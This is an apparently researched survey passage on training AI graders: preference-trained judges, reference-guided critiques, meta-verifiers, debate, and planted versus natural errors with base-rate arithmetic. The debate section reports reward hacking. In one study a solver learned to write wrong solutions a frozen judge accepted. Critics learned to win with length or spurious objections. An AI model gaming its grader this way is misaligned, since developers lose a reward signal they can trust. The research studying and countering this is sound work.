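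Training uses direct preference optimisation. For a good judgment j⁺ and a bad one j⁻, the main loss is

L = −log σ( η [ log(π(j⁺)/π₀(j⁺)) − log(π(j⁻)/π₀(j⁻)) ] )

where π is the probability that the judge in training gives to a judgment, π₀ is the original model's probability, and η is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the judge becomes more likely than the original model to write the good judgment and less likely to write the bad one. The table gives the share of test pairs on which each version picked the better answer:

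| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Trained to imitate good judgments only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Contrasting judgments, no hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Contrasting judgments, with hints | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Reward model that returns only a score | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |

Training a grader to imitate good judgments achieved almost nothing. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because good judgments of different pairs of answers can have nearly the same wording. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" is right for some pairs, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is right for others, so a model that imitates both learns the phrasing they share. Training it on contrasting judgments of the same pair teaches it how they differ.

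But the labels still depend only on the verdict, and the judge's written reasons can be wrong even when its verdict is right. In one test question, soldiers build a 2,000-metre line, averaging 350 metres a day for three days. The first answer subtracted 1,050 from 2,000 and got 1,400 instead of 950. Con-J called this answer "straightforward and accurate", then correctly preferred the other one. When people rated 100 examples, they scored the trained judge's reasons higher for correctness than the untrained judge's (3.47 against 2.95 out of 5), but no higher for how well they supported its verdicts. GPT-4o's ratings of a larger set suggest that the reasons supported the verdicts less well as training went on.

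A version of the judge that learned to output only its choice did about as well on ordinary tests as the one that also wrote reasons. Writing reasons helped when the training data were misleading. In one experiment, the researchers padded the better answer in every training pair, so a judge could succeed by choosing the longer answer. On test pairs where the better answer was shorter, the judge that wrote reasons was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the one that did not.

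Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the quality of the reasons directly in a pilot experiment. They used GPT-4o to divide good mathematics judgments into those with flawless reasons and the rest, then trained a separate judge on 3,181 examples from each group. The judge trained on flawless reasons reached 67.6% accuracy. The other reached 64.3%, barely above the untrained model. However, the two groups covered different questions, and some of the gap may come from that, because flawless reasons are easier to write for clear-cut questions.

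### Critiques written with a solution in view

A critic that cannot solve a problem tends to approve whatever it reads. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this "rubber-stamping", and their method, SCRIT, tries to prevent it by showing the critic a correct solution while it writes its training data. The critic, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, works as follows:

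1. It reads a correct solution by another model and notes the main ideas and likely pitfalls.
2. It checks the target solution step by step and stops at the first error.
3. It states whether the solution is correct and where it first goes wrong.
4. It corrects the solution from that point on.

A reference can produce a different kind of bad critique. Given the correct price of $66 for the coat, the critic might approve the combined percentages, approve 80 × 0.85 = 68, and then say that the last line is wrong. Its verdict is right, but it hasn't found the error. To filter out such critiques, the same model checks the correction without seeing the reference. It should reject a correction that accepts 80 × 0.85 and still ends at $66. However, this check is limited by the model's own judgment, and the same model approved solutions too readily in the first place.

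Seven models supplied 665,000 solutions, half of them wrong, and 51.4% of the critiques passed the check. The researchers trained the critic on 170,000 of these critiques, leaving out the references so that it had to learn to work without them. The share of deliberately incorrect solutions it corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%, but on its own solutions the figure rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%.

Tang and colleagues also compared ways of writing critiques for the same problems and solutions. Correction accuracy in the table is an average over three sets of solutions. The error-finding score resembles ProcessBench's but also requires a valid correction.

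| Critiques used in training | Correction accuracy | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| Written without a reference | 55.1% | 38.7% |
| Written about bugs the model had planted | 49.0% | unstable |
| Written with a reference, then checked | 58.3% | 45.1% |

The planted bugs were mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables, and training on them left the critic worse at correcting solutions than no training. Correction accuracy is an imperfect measure of criticism, because a model can succeed by ignoring the flawed solution and solving the problem from scratch. That shortcut helps less with finding errors. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples, leaving out the check on corrections lowered the error-finding score from 40.2% to 37.2% and correction accuracy by less than a point.

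The check also shifts the training set toward easier problems, since it passed 91.8% of critiques on grade-school problems but 27.1% on Olympiad ones. This shift may not make the trained model worse. In another of the 10,000-example experiments, training on critiques of problems on which the seven models mostly agreed produced a better error-finder than training on critiques of problems on which they disagreed more. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model writes better critiques of easier problems.

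In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) combine reference solutions with a wider range of natural errors. They train a solver by reinforcement learning and save its attempts throughout training, so the collection includes mistakes from early on and from when the solver is much better. They did not test whether this variety helps. A small model then critiques each attempt. It sees the correct solution but is told not to mention it, and the researchers keep the critiques whose verdicts match the answer check.

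This filter is weaker than SCRIT's because a critique can pass whatever reasons it gives. People checked 30 retained critiques from each of two sets and found only 80.0% and 76.7% accurate. Roughly one in five examples therefore trained the critic on a bad reason for a correct verdict. The next stage, reinforcement learning, again rewarded only the verdict, so nothing in it corrected those reasons.

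The resulting critic was still useful for choosing answers. It wrote 16 critiques of each of 16 solutions, and a solution's vote counted for more if more of its critiques approved it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter solver and critic, this raised accuracy from 55.7% for plain majority voting to 58.2%, and with 7-billion-parameter models from 61.8% to 63.0%. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the smaller critic did no better than plain voting (55.5%). Averaging 16 verdicts can hide a lot of bad reasoning, which would matter more to someone who had to act on a single critique.

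### Checking whether the reported errors exist

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained one model to grade proofs and another to check the first one's criticism. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, generated proofs with a language model, and had mathematicians score a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The grader lists the flaws it finds in a proof and predicts the score. At first, if it used the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the grader's.

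The mathematicians then scored the critiques too. A critique gets 0 if every error it reports is spurious and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all are real, its wording is accurate and its score fits what it found. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores, and the researchers multiplied the critic's reward by its prediction. Suppose mathematicians would give the near-miss coat solution 0:

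| Critique of the near miss | Predicted score | Reward for score alone | Quality of critique | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tax applies to the reduced price | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 × 0.85 is not 68 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No errors found | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which tell it to accept a critique that reports no errors even if the proof is obviously wrong. Only the predicted score penalises a missed error. The lucky coat solution miscalculates the discount and leaves out the tax, but a critic that mentions only the tax and predicts 0 still gets full reward. Mentioning the discount error too wouldn't raise the reward, and could halve it if the critic got the details wrong. CriticGPT caught more bugs when it was also free to invent more, whereas this reward pushes a critic towards reporting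 only the errors it is surest of.

With the combined reward, the average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The true improvement may be smaller, because the critic was trained to earn high scores from the same meta-verifier that measured the gain.

The researchers deal with missed errors by having the critic write several critiques of each new proof. The meta-verifier then runs several checks on each critique that reports a problem. If majority votes among these checks confirm enough of the critiques that give the lowest score, the proof receives that score as its label. If no critique finds a genuine problem, the label is 1. All other proofs go to a human expert or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed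 well with those of experts. If every critique missed an error, the flawed proof would still enter the training data labelled as sound.

The same idea applies to the model that writes the proofs, which must also criticise its own work. The proof's score makes up 76% of the model's reward, and the score for its self-criticism makes up the other 24%. If the model writes a worthless proof and accurately says so, it receives 0.24, but if it claims the proof is perfect, it receives nothing.

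Rewarding good reasons can improve verdicts as well. When Lai and colleagues rewarded their 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts with sound reasons, the share with unsound reasons fell to 29.2%, compared with 46.9% under verdict-only training, and accuracy on the same test rose from 75.5% to 76.3%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing, so the judge may partly have learned to imitate Gemini's explanations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, avoided this by using reasons written by people. Their reward is a score for matching those reasons if the verdict is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. The judge recovered 37% of the human reasons, up from 25%, and scored higher than a judge trained on verdicts alone, by 7 points on JudgeBench and 3 on RM-Bench.

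### Debate as a source of misleading arguments

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge decides between them. When one answer is right, the other model has to make the best case it can for a wrong one. If the developer knows the right answer, every such debate provides a misleading argument that can be labeled as misleading, and a developer would need such examples to train a judge.

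Few researchers have used debates to train judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 569 debates between people, each labelled with the correct answer, and it became a more accurate judge. When they also trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning, its accuracy fell. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on people's judgments of earlier debates and of "consultancies", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Before fine-tuning, the model sided with the adviser 72% of the time. Afterwards, it was more accurate in both settings, and its confidence better predicted whether it was right. These are the clearest signs that exposure to misleading arguments improves a judge.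 But neither experiment compared debates with an equal number of ordinary labelled examples, so the judges may have improved mainly through practice at the task.

Arnesen and colleagues then stopped training the judge and trained the debaters, two copies of a small Llama model, to win. The questions were about short stories that only the debaters could read, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Advisers trained without an opponent quoted less and repeated themselves more, and training them did not make the judge more accurate. Their tricks also worked less reliably on a different judge.

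Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two opposing arguments written independently, and 68% with one adviser. Most of the benefit came from reading both sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar result for code and logic, where everyone sees the same information. Most of the gain there came from the critic's opening position, and debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

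Other debate studies test the judge without training it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people and models about little-known technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Many had started with a false belief about the topic, so they had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which suggests that a debate can lead an untrained judge to abandon correct answers, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

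Misleading critiques can still be useful in training if the judge doesn't learn from them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to argue that solutions were wrong, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable, and the solver reached 74.7% and held it. A solver trained with an answer check reached 77.3%.

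Kenton and colleagues had to limit their critic to 150 words because the judge favoured length. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues also saw a critic learn to win with spurious objections, even as the solver's accuracy rose. Both teams used mathematics problems with known answers, so any critique that persuaded the judge to reject a correct solution could be labelled as misleading. Kenton and colleagues withheld the answers from debate training, to imitate tasks where nobody has them, and left the judge unchanged. Retraining the judge on the critiques that had fooled it would show whether it can learn to resist them.

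## Do graders trained on planted mistakes catch real ones?

Planted errors are easy to produce and already labeled, but most of the errors a grader encounters in use are natural. Training CriticGPT on bugs that people inserted also made it better at finding natural ones. Other models learned to catch planted errors almost perfectly but missed most natural errors on the same task.

### Teaching models to catch their own slips

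The clearest failure is in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They tested whether planted mistakes could teach a language model to correct itself with less computation than reinforcement learning, an idea they took from self-driving cars. A car trained only on perfect driving never learns to return to the centre of its lane, so engineers shift the camera view during training and teach the car to steer back.

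The experiments used three small models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers step by step, and the other was to complete a 4 × 4 Sudoku, each time filling a cell that had only one possible number. For each task, one copy of each model trained on correct solutions only. A second copy trained on a set in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four errors planted at random steps. Each planted error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The loss covered the admission and the correction but not the error, so the model did not learn to make mistakes.

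The researchers designed the planted errors to resemble natural ones. They trained models on correct multiplications and read the mistakes those models then made. Half of the errors they planted in additions were missing or unnecessary carries, and the rest changed one or two digits or shifted the result by up to 100. In Sudoku, half of the planted moves were invalid and half filled a cell whose number was not yet certain.

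Each test gave a model a partial solution that ended in an error and let it continue. The model counted as recognising the error if its next step admitted it, and as correcting the error if the step after that was right. Some of the errors were planted, and the others were natural errors made by the copy trained only on correct solutions, which stood in for the model's own mistakes.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
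|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Final answers improved little. Accuracy in multiplication rose by less than 5% at best. In Sudoku it rose by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama but did not rise for Gemma.

### The right errors in the wrong places

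For multiplication, the researchers largely ruled out the explanation that the planted errors did not include the ones the models really make. They took 100 flawed solutions by each model, cut each one off just before its first error, and had their program generate 10,000 planted errors for the next step. The model's exact error appeared among these in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. They report no such check for Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition fell furthest, so missing types of error may explain part of that fall.

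The researchers also considered whether the models failed because checking a sum is about as hard as doing it. To test this, they added Sudoku, where checking a move takes much less work than finding one, but recognition collapsed there too.

The researchers concluded that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted ones do not. A model that usually carries correctly may still drop a carry in a sum it finds hard. The program planted errors at random steps, many of which the model could probably have done correctly. A planted error at such a step conflicts with what the model would have written, unlike an error the model makes itself. The coverage figures don't capture this difference, because they show only that the program could reproduce a model's error once it had the right step. In training, the program did not target the steps that models find hard.

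Suppose a model knows that 80 × 0.75 is 60 but believes that successive percentages can be added. It can spot a planted "80 × 0.75 = 62" by redoing the multiplication. But when it checks the near miss, which adds the percentages, it will add them too and get the same wrong result.

Some of the data fit this account well. Qwen sometimes wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the same wrong step, as if that were still its best answer. Making its output more random did not significantly change how often it corrected errors. The paper is inconsistent about how common the repetition was. It reports repetition in 25% of Qwen's uncorrected multiplication errors, but also says that models almost always repeated an error that they recognised and failed to correct. By the rates in the table, the second claim would put the figure at about 60%.

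The difference between models also fits. The program assigned a probability above 15% to the exact natural error in about 70% of Qwen's cases but only 30% of Gemma's, and Qwen recognised far more of its multiplication errors. But Qwen was a specialised mathematics model that solved 92% of the multiplications after training on correct solutions, so it may have been better at checking them.

The explanation is harder to reconcile with the researchers' finding that more complex ways of choosing where to plant errors did not help. It is unclear whether any of these methods targeted the steps that models find hard. A direct test would show a model the same type of error at steps where it usually succeeds and at steps where it usually fails.

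These results may not apply to most graders. The models had to interrupt a solution in progress, and the natural errors came from a near copy of themselves. A separate grader reads finished work, often by a different model, and need not miss the same errors as that model. The risk of missing real errors is greater when the grader and the solver are the same model. Tang and colleagues' critic, for example, improved much more at correcting deliberately wrong solutions than at correcting its own. The Berkeley researchers also did not penalise needless corrections, so their results do not show how often the models would raise false alarms.

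### A separate grader with a few hard cases

Planted errors worked better in *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), which trained a separate grader to check answers to questions that require facts from several passages, such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country. One model answers the question a step at a time, and the grader, based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, checks each step against the passages before the next one begins. If the grader finds an error, it names the type, explains the problem and suggests what to do instead.

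A larger model planted about 7,600 errors for training, covering ten types in four groups. Procedural errors include repeating a step, going off topic and continuing after the answer is found. Attribution errors misuse the passages, for example by contradicting them, adding a fact they do not contain or skipping a necessary link. A logical error draws a conclusion that does not follow, and a final-answer error gives an answer that the steps do not support.

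The researchers then looked for mistakes that the first version of the grader kept making, such as confusing similar names or mishandling comparisons between numbers. They had the larger model label 848 further examples of these hard cases and added them to the training set. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over five answering models:

| Question set | No grader | Grader trained on planted errors | With hard cases added |
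|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 80.8% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| HotpotQA | 85.5% | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| MuSiQue | 63.9% | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| Average | 76.7% | 82.7% | 85.6% |

The answering models were trying to get the questions right, so their errors were natural. Planted errors alone produced about two-thirds of the total gain. The hard cases added another 2.9 points on average and 4.2 on MuSiQue, whose questions need the longest chains of reasoning. The benefit varied from 0.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 6.1 for a Llama model. Kwon and colleagues did not try adding 848 more planted errors instead, so some of the gain may come from more data, although 848 is a small addition to a training set of about 11,500 examples.

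The table measures correct answers, which the grader could increase without catching more errors if its suggestions help the answering model solve the problem. The Llama model answered 77.9% of questions correctly when it saw only the grader's explanations of its errors, and 85.4% when it saw only the suggestions.

The types of error may also have made transfer easier. Of the errors the grader reported in use, 64.1% were procedural. A repeated step looks much the same whether someone planted it or a model wrote it by accident, and a grader can find it by rereading the earlier steps. The grader could also check factual claims against the passages, whereas the Berkeley models had only their own arithmetic to check multiplication.

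### When the planted test picks the wrong method

*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same graders on planted and natural errors. The graders read the record of a task that a team of AI agents failed, and identify which agent was at fault and what it did wrong. To make training examples, the researchers took successful runs and had a language model alter an agent's instructions or output. They kept a run only if the team then failed. The 14 types of planted error came from an earlier analysis of more than 150 real failures, so the categories were realistic.

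The natural test was Who&When, a set of 184 failures in which people had identified the agent at fault. The table shows F1 scores, in the usual sense rather than ProcessBench's, for naming the right agent:

| Model | Training on planted errors | Planted test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| | Imitation | 60.0 | 43.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 50.8 |
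| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| | Imitation | 76.5 | 51.1 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| | Imitation | 64.8 | 45.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 45.9 | 50.9 |

In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce the correct diagnosis. This more than doubled the 14-billion-parameter model's score on planted errors but added only about one point on natural ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own diagnosis and earns partial credit for naming the right agent or the right type of error. For all three models, imitation did better on the planted test and reinforcement learning did better on the natural one, so a developer with only the planted test would have chosen the method that was worse at diagnosing natural errors. The natural test had 184 failures, so a gap of a few points for any one model could be chance, but the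 gap was in the same direction for all three.

With more imitation training, scores on planted errors kept rising, while scores on natural ones peaked after two passes through the training data and then fell. Kong and colleagues think the models had begun to learn the style of the planted examples. The researchers used the test on natural errors to decide when to stop training, so the imitation-trained models' scores on that test may be slightly too high.

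### Transfer to ordinary sound work

A grader also has to recognise real work that is sound, which can differ from the sound work in its training set. *HalluPeer* (2026) shows why this matters. It trained detectors to find statements in peer reviews that misrepresent the paper under review, such as a wrong number or a misnamed method. The detectors were trained only on planted errors in reviews for one machine-learning conference, then tested on 1,161 real reviews for another. Two experts read the real reviews without seeing any detector's output and found errors in 20 of them.

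| Detector | Flawed reviews found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 264 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 |

The paper emphasises that the larger trained model found every error. But the untrained version missed only one, and a difference of one or two reviews in 20 could easily be chance. False alarms fell by a quarter for the larger model and a third for the smaller one, which is stronger evidence that the training transferred. The larger model still flagged 272 reviews to find 20 flawed ones, whereas Claude flagged only 20, of which 17 were flawed.

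False alarms were also more common on real reviews than in the planted test. The larger model's scores on planted errors imply that it flagged about 13% of sound reviews in that test, but it flagged 22% of sound real reviews. When the researchers inspected flagged reviews in a larger collection, they found that the detector sometimes flagged a review for exaggerated claims that the reviewer had quoted from the paper. For the planted data, they had also favoured reviews whose main points matched the paper's final assessment, so the sound reviews in that test may have been easier to judge than ordinary ones.

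*HalluPeer*'s real reviews contain too few errors to show whether natural ones were harder to find. *HalluGen* (2025) offers some evidence from another field, software that restores degraded images and sometimes invents details. It tested how well a detector trained on planted details could tell flawed images from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.91 when the planted details conflicted with the original data and 0.77 when they were consistent with it. On real output from restoration software, it scored 0.73. That is well below 0.91 but close to 0.77, so most of what the detector had learned about the harder planted errors seems to have carried over.

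### What a held-out set of planted errors can measure

Developers often set aside some of their planted errors for testing. This shows whether the grader has learned more than the individual training examples, and which types of planted error it still misses. Changing how the test errors are made can reveal more. *HalluPeer* tested its detector on new sets of errors planted by two other language models, and the detector's F1 score changed by only one or two points on average. The detector had therefore learned more than the habits of the model that planted its training errors. But all three models followed the same instructions and list of error types, and the new test sets did not reveal the extra false alarms on real reviews.

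If all the planted examples share a giveaway, the held-out ones have it too. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on news articles in which a language model wrote every false version and a person wrote every true one. The detectors saw only the article, with no source to check it against. A detector could do well on such data by recognising machine-written text, and testing it on more articles of the same kind would not expose the problem.

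The researchers therefore collected 290 stories that fact-checkers had identified as false and paired them with true articles. The detectors' F1 scores, averaged across true and false items, ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, so they had learned something that worked outside the planted data. An analysis of the Russian articles found that the detectors responded to signs of both falsehood and machine writing, to degrees that varied by model. Even the test on real stories may have been too easy, because the true articles came from the same news outlets as the training data, while the false items were claims and articles as they had circulated. A detector could gain an advantage by recognising professional news writing.

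A high score on a planted test set shows that a method can trace planted causes, but not what share of natural errors it would find, even if the set is much larger than a natural one. *ReCast* (2026) trains and tests a method for tracing agents' errors on Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failures, compared with 184 in Who&When. All 12,326 come from planting errors in successful runs and keeping only the errors that made the run fail. This gives a reliable label for the cause of each failure, but leaves out errors that the agents recovered from.

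Some papers compromise between planting errors and waiting for natural ones. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call errors "semi-natural" when a model makes them by itself under conditions chosen to make errors likely, such as having to answer a question without the necessary information. They warn that such sets contain too many of the failures that those conditions produce. *AgenTracer* (2025) combines planted faults with natural failures. It labels the natural failures without a human annotator by trying corrections to find the step that decided the outcome.

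For the final test, a developer still needs natural work, both flawed and sound, that was not used in training or in decisions such as when to stop training. Collecting it can be slow. For *HalluPeer*'s real test, experts read about 58 reviews for every flawed one they found, and the 20 they found are too few to measure recall precisely. The 1,141 sound reviews were enough to show that the detectors raised far too many false alarms to be used without further checking.

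## What share of the training examples should be flawed?

Only 20 of the 1,161 real reviews in the *HalluPeer* test contained an error. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the sound reviews would raise 57 false alarms, nearly three for every flawed review. How far a grader's flags can be trusted therefore depends partly on what share of the work it checks is flawed. The share of flawed examples in training also matters, because it affects how readily the grader flags work and sometimes how well it separates sound work from flawed. The two shares need not match. Training on roughly equal numbers of sound and flawed examples often works well, but a grader trained that way tends to flag too much when most of the work it checks is sound.

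### One grader, three base rates

Suppose a grader catches 90% of flawed work and wrongly flags 5% of sound work. In a pile of 10,000 items, it would flag the following:

| Flawed work in the pile | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| One item in 20 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| One for every 2,000 sound | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |

The grader has the same recall and false-alarm rate in every row. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites the last ratio as an estimate for buggy and correct programs. At that ratio, at least half of the grader's reports would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one correct program in 2,200.

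By the same arithmetic, a grader's precision, the share of the answers it accepts that are right, depends on how often the model in training is right. This complicates comparisons between graders during reinforcement learning. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, 70% of the accepted answers are right. Once the model is right 80% of the time, the same grader's figure is 97%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trained a model on programming problems with several graders, warns that the graders' measured precision may partly reflect differences between the models trained with them.

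### Correcting a score for a new base rate

If a grader's scores are reliable probabilities, a developer can adjust them without retraining. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds of a flaw in use) / (odds of a flaw in training)

Suppose a grader trained on examples of which half were flawed gives a solution a 90% probability of being flawed, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds of a flaw in its training examples were 1 to 1. If 5% of the work it grades in use is flawed, the odds there are 1 to 19. The corrected odds for this solution are then 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. With one flawed item per 2,000 sound ones, the probability would be under 0.5%.

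The correction multiplies every solution's odds by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. A grader that ranks the near-miss coat solution above the tax-first one will still do so afterwards. The correction has the same effect as moving the pass mark. A developer who wants to flag any solution that is more likely flawed than not would use a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected score, which here means 0.95 on the original one.

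The correction assumes that only the proportion of flawed work changes between training and use, and that flawed and sound work each look the same in both. Moving from planted to natural errors breaks this assumption. *HalluPeer*'s move to real reviews also broke it. The larger detector flagged a larger share of sound reviews there, which a change in the base rate alone cannot cause, because the false-alarm rate is calculated only from sound reviews. The correction also doesn't apply directly to scores from the pairwise loss, which are not probabilities.

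### A bug detector trained in two stages

He and colleagues tested both kinds of change on small bugs in Python code. These included variable misuse, where the programmer writes the wrong variable, and wrong-operator bugs, such as "==" in place of "!=". Their detectors predate today's language models and are weak by current standards, but the experiments separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of using real bugs.

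The researchers first trained a detector for variable misuse on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with planted bugs. It was nearly perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they also added a large amount of correct code to the test set, precision dropped to 3%. The detector missed many real bugs because they differed from the planted ones, and it was imprecise mainly because real code contains so few bugs.

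Their remedy was a second stage of training on real bugs at a realistic ratio. For variable misuse, this stage had 626 bugs and 118,888 correct functions, or about 190 correct functions for each bug. The test came from different code repositories and had a similar ratio, with 336 bugs among 61,539 correct functions. That is still far less skewed than one in 2,000. He and colleagues also tried other ways of ordering the training data:

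| Training | Variable misuse: precision | Variable misuse: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs at a realistic ratio only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both sets mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Balanced planted bugs, then planted bugs at a realistic ratio | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
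| Balanced planted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic ratio | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

For variable misuse, these percentages imply that the detector trained only on balanced planted bugs flagged about 3,470 functions to find 119 bugs. After the second stage with real bugs, it flagged 71 functions and found 46 bugs. The share of correct functions it wrongly flagged fell from 5.4% to 0.04%. A programmer might well prefer the shorter list, but it leaves out 73 bugs that the earlier detector caught. The trade-off was much better for wrong operators, where precision rose fivefold and recall fell by only five points.

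The last two rows differ only in whether the second stage used planted or real bugs. With planted bugs, the detector learned to report less often but missed nearly every bug. Training on real bugs at the same ratio improved both precision and recall.

Starting with real bugs alone failed for variable misuse because the detector could reach about 99.5% accuracy on its training data by labelling every function bug-free. Mixing the planted-bug and real-bug sets also failed. He and colleagues explain that the planted bugs so outnumbered the real ones that the real ones had little effect. About 36% of the mixture was also flawed, so it hardly prepared the detector for a test with one bug in 184 functions.

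The researchers measured average precision, which summarises precision across all possible pass marks, to see whether the second stage improved the ranking or only made the detector more cautious. They kept the same real bugs in the second stage and increased the amount of correct code from one function per bug to the full ratio. Average precision rose from 7.4 to 21.0 for variable misuse and from 19.8 to 39.9 for wrong operators. Moving the pass mark cannot raise average precision, so the ranking must have improved.

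However, the number of functions grew with the ratio. For variable misuse, the second stage had about 1,250 functions at one to one and almost 120,000 at the full ratio. The detector may have improved because it saw a wider variety of correct code, not because correct code made up a larger share of the examples. A cleaner test would use all the correct functions in every run and vary only how much they count in the loss.

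The precision held up fairly well outside the test set. He and colleagues scanned 1,118 other repositories for variable misuse and checked 100 of the 427 warnings by hand. They found 50 bugs, 10 lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 false alarms. Precision alone can still be a poor guide. When they applied the same two stages to an older type of network, that network reached 57% precision on the variable-misuse test. It flagged only seven functions, four of them buggy, and missed the other 332 bugs.

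### Why step labels lean towards "sound"

Process reward models usually learn from mostly sound steps. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are labelled correct. *Athena* (2025) puts the share at 76%, with 12% neutral and 12% bad, so clearly flawed steps may make up only about one in eight.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that cross-entropy training on such data makes graders too willing to accept a step. Its evidence is a comparison on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step grading:

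| Grader | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Four of the five graders lean towards accepting steps, but GenPRM wrongly flags almost half of the sound ones. The comparison also cannot show that skewed training data caused the graders to lean this way, since they differ in many other ways. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model rather than a process reward model, also accepts more than 40% of flawed steps, so some of the errors may simply be hard to spot.

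### Comparing two possible next steps

The paper's remedy, PRISM, uses a pairwise loss to train the grader to compare steps. Each training pair contains a sound and a flawed continuation of the same partial solution, so the training is balanced however skewed the original labels were. The grader also can't tell the two continuations apart by the difficulty of the problem or the quality of the earlier steps, because these are identical.

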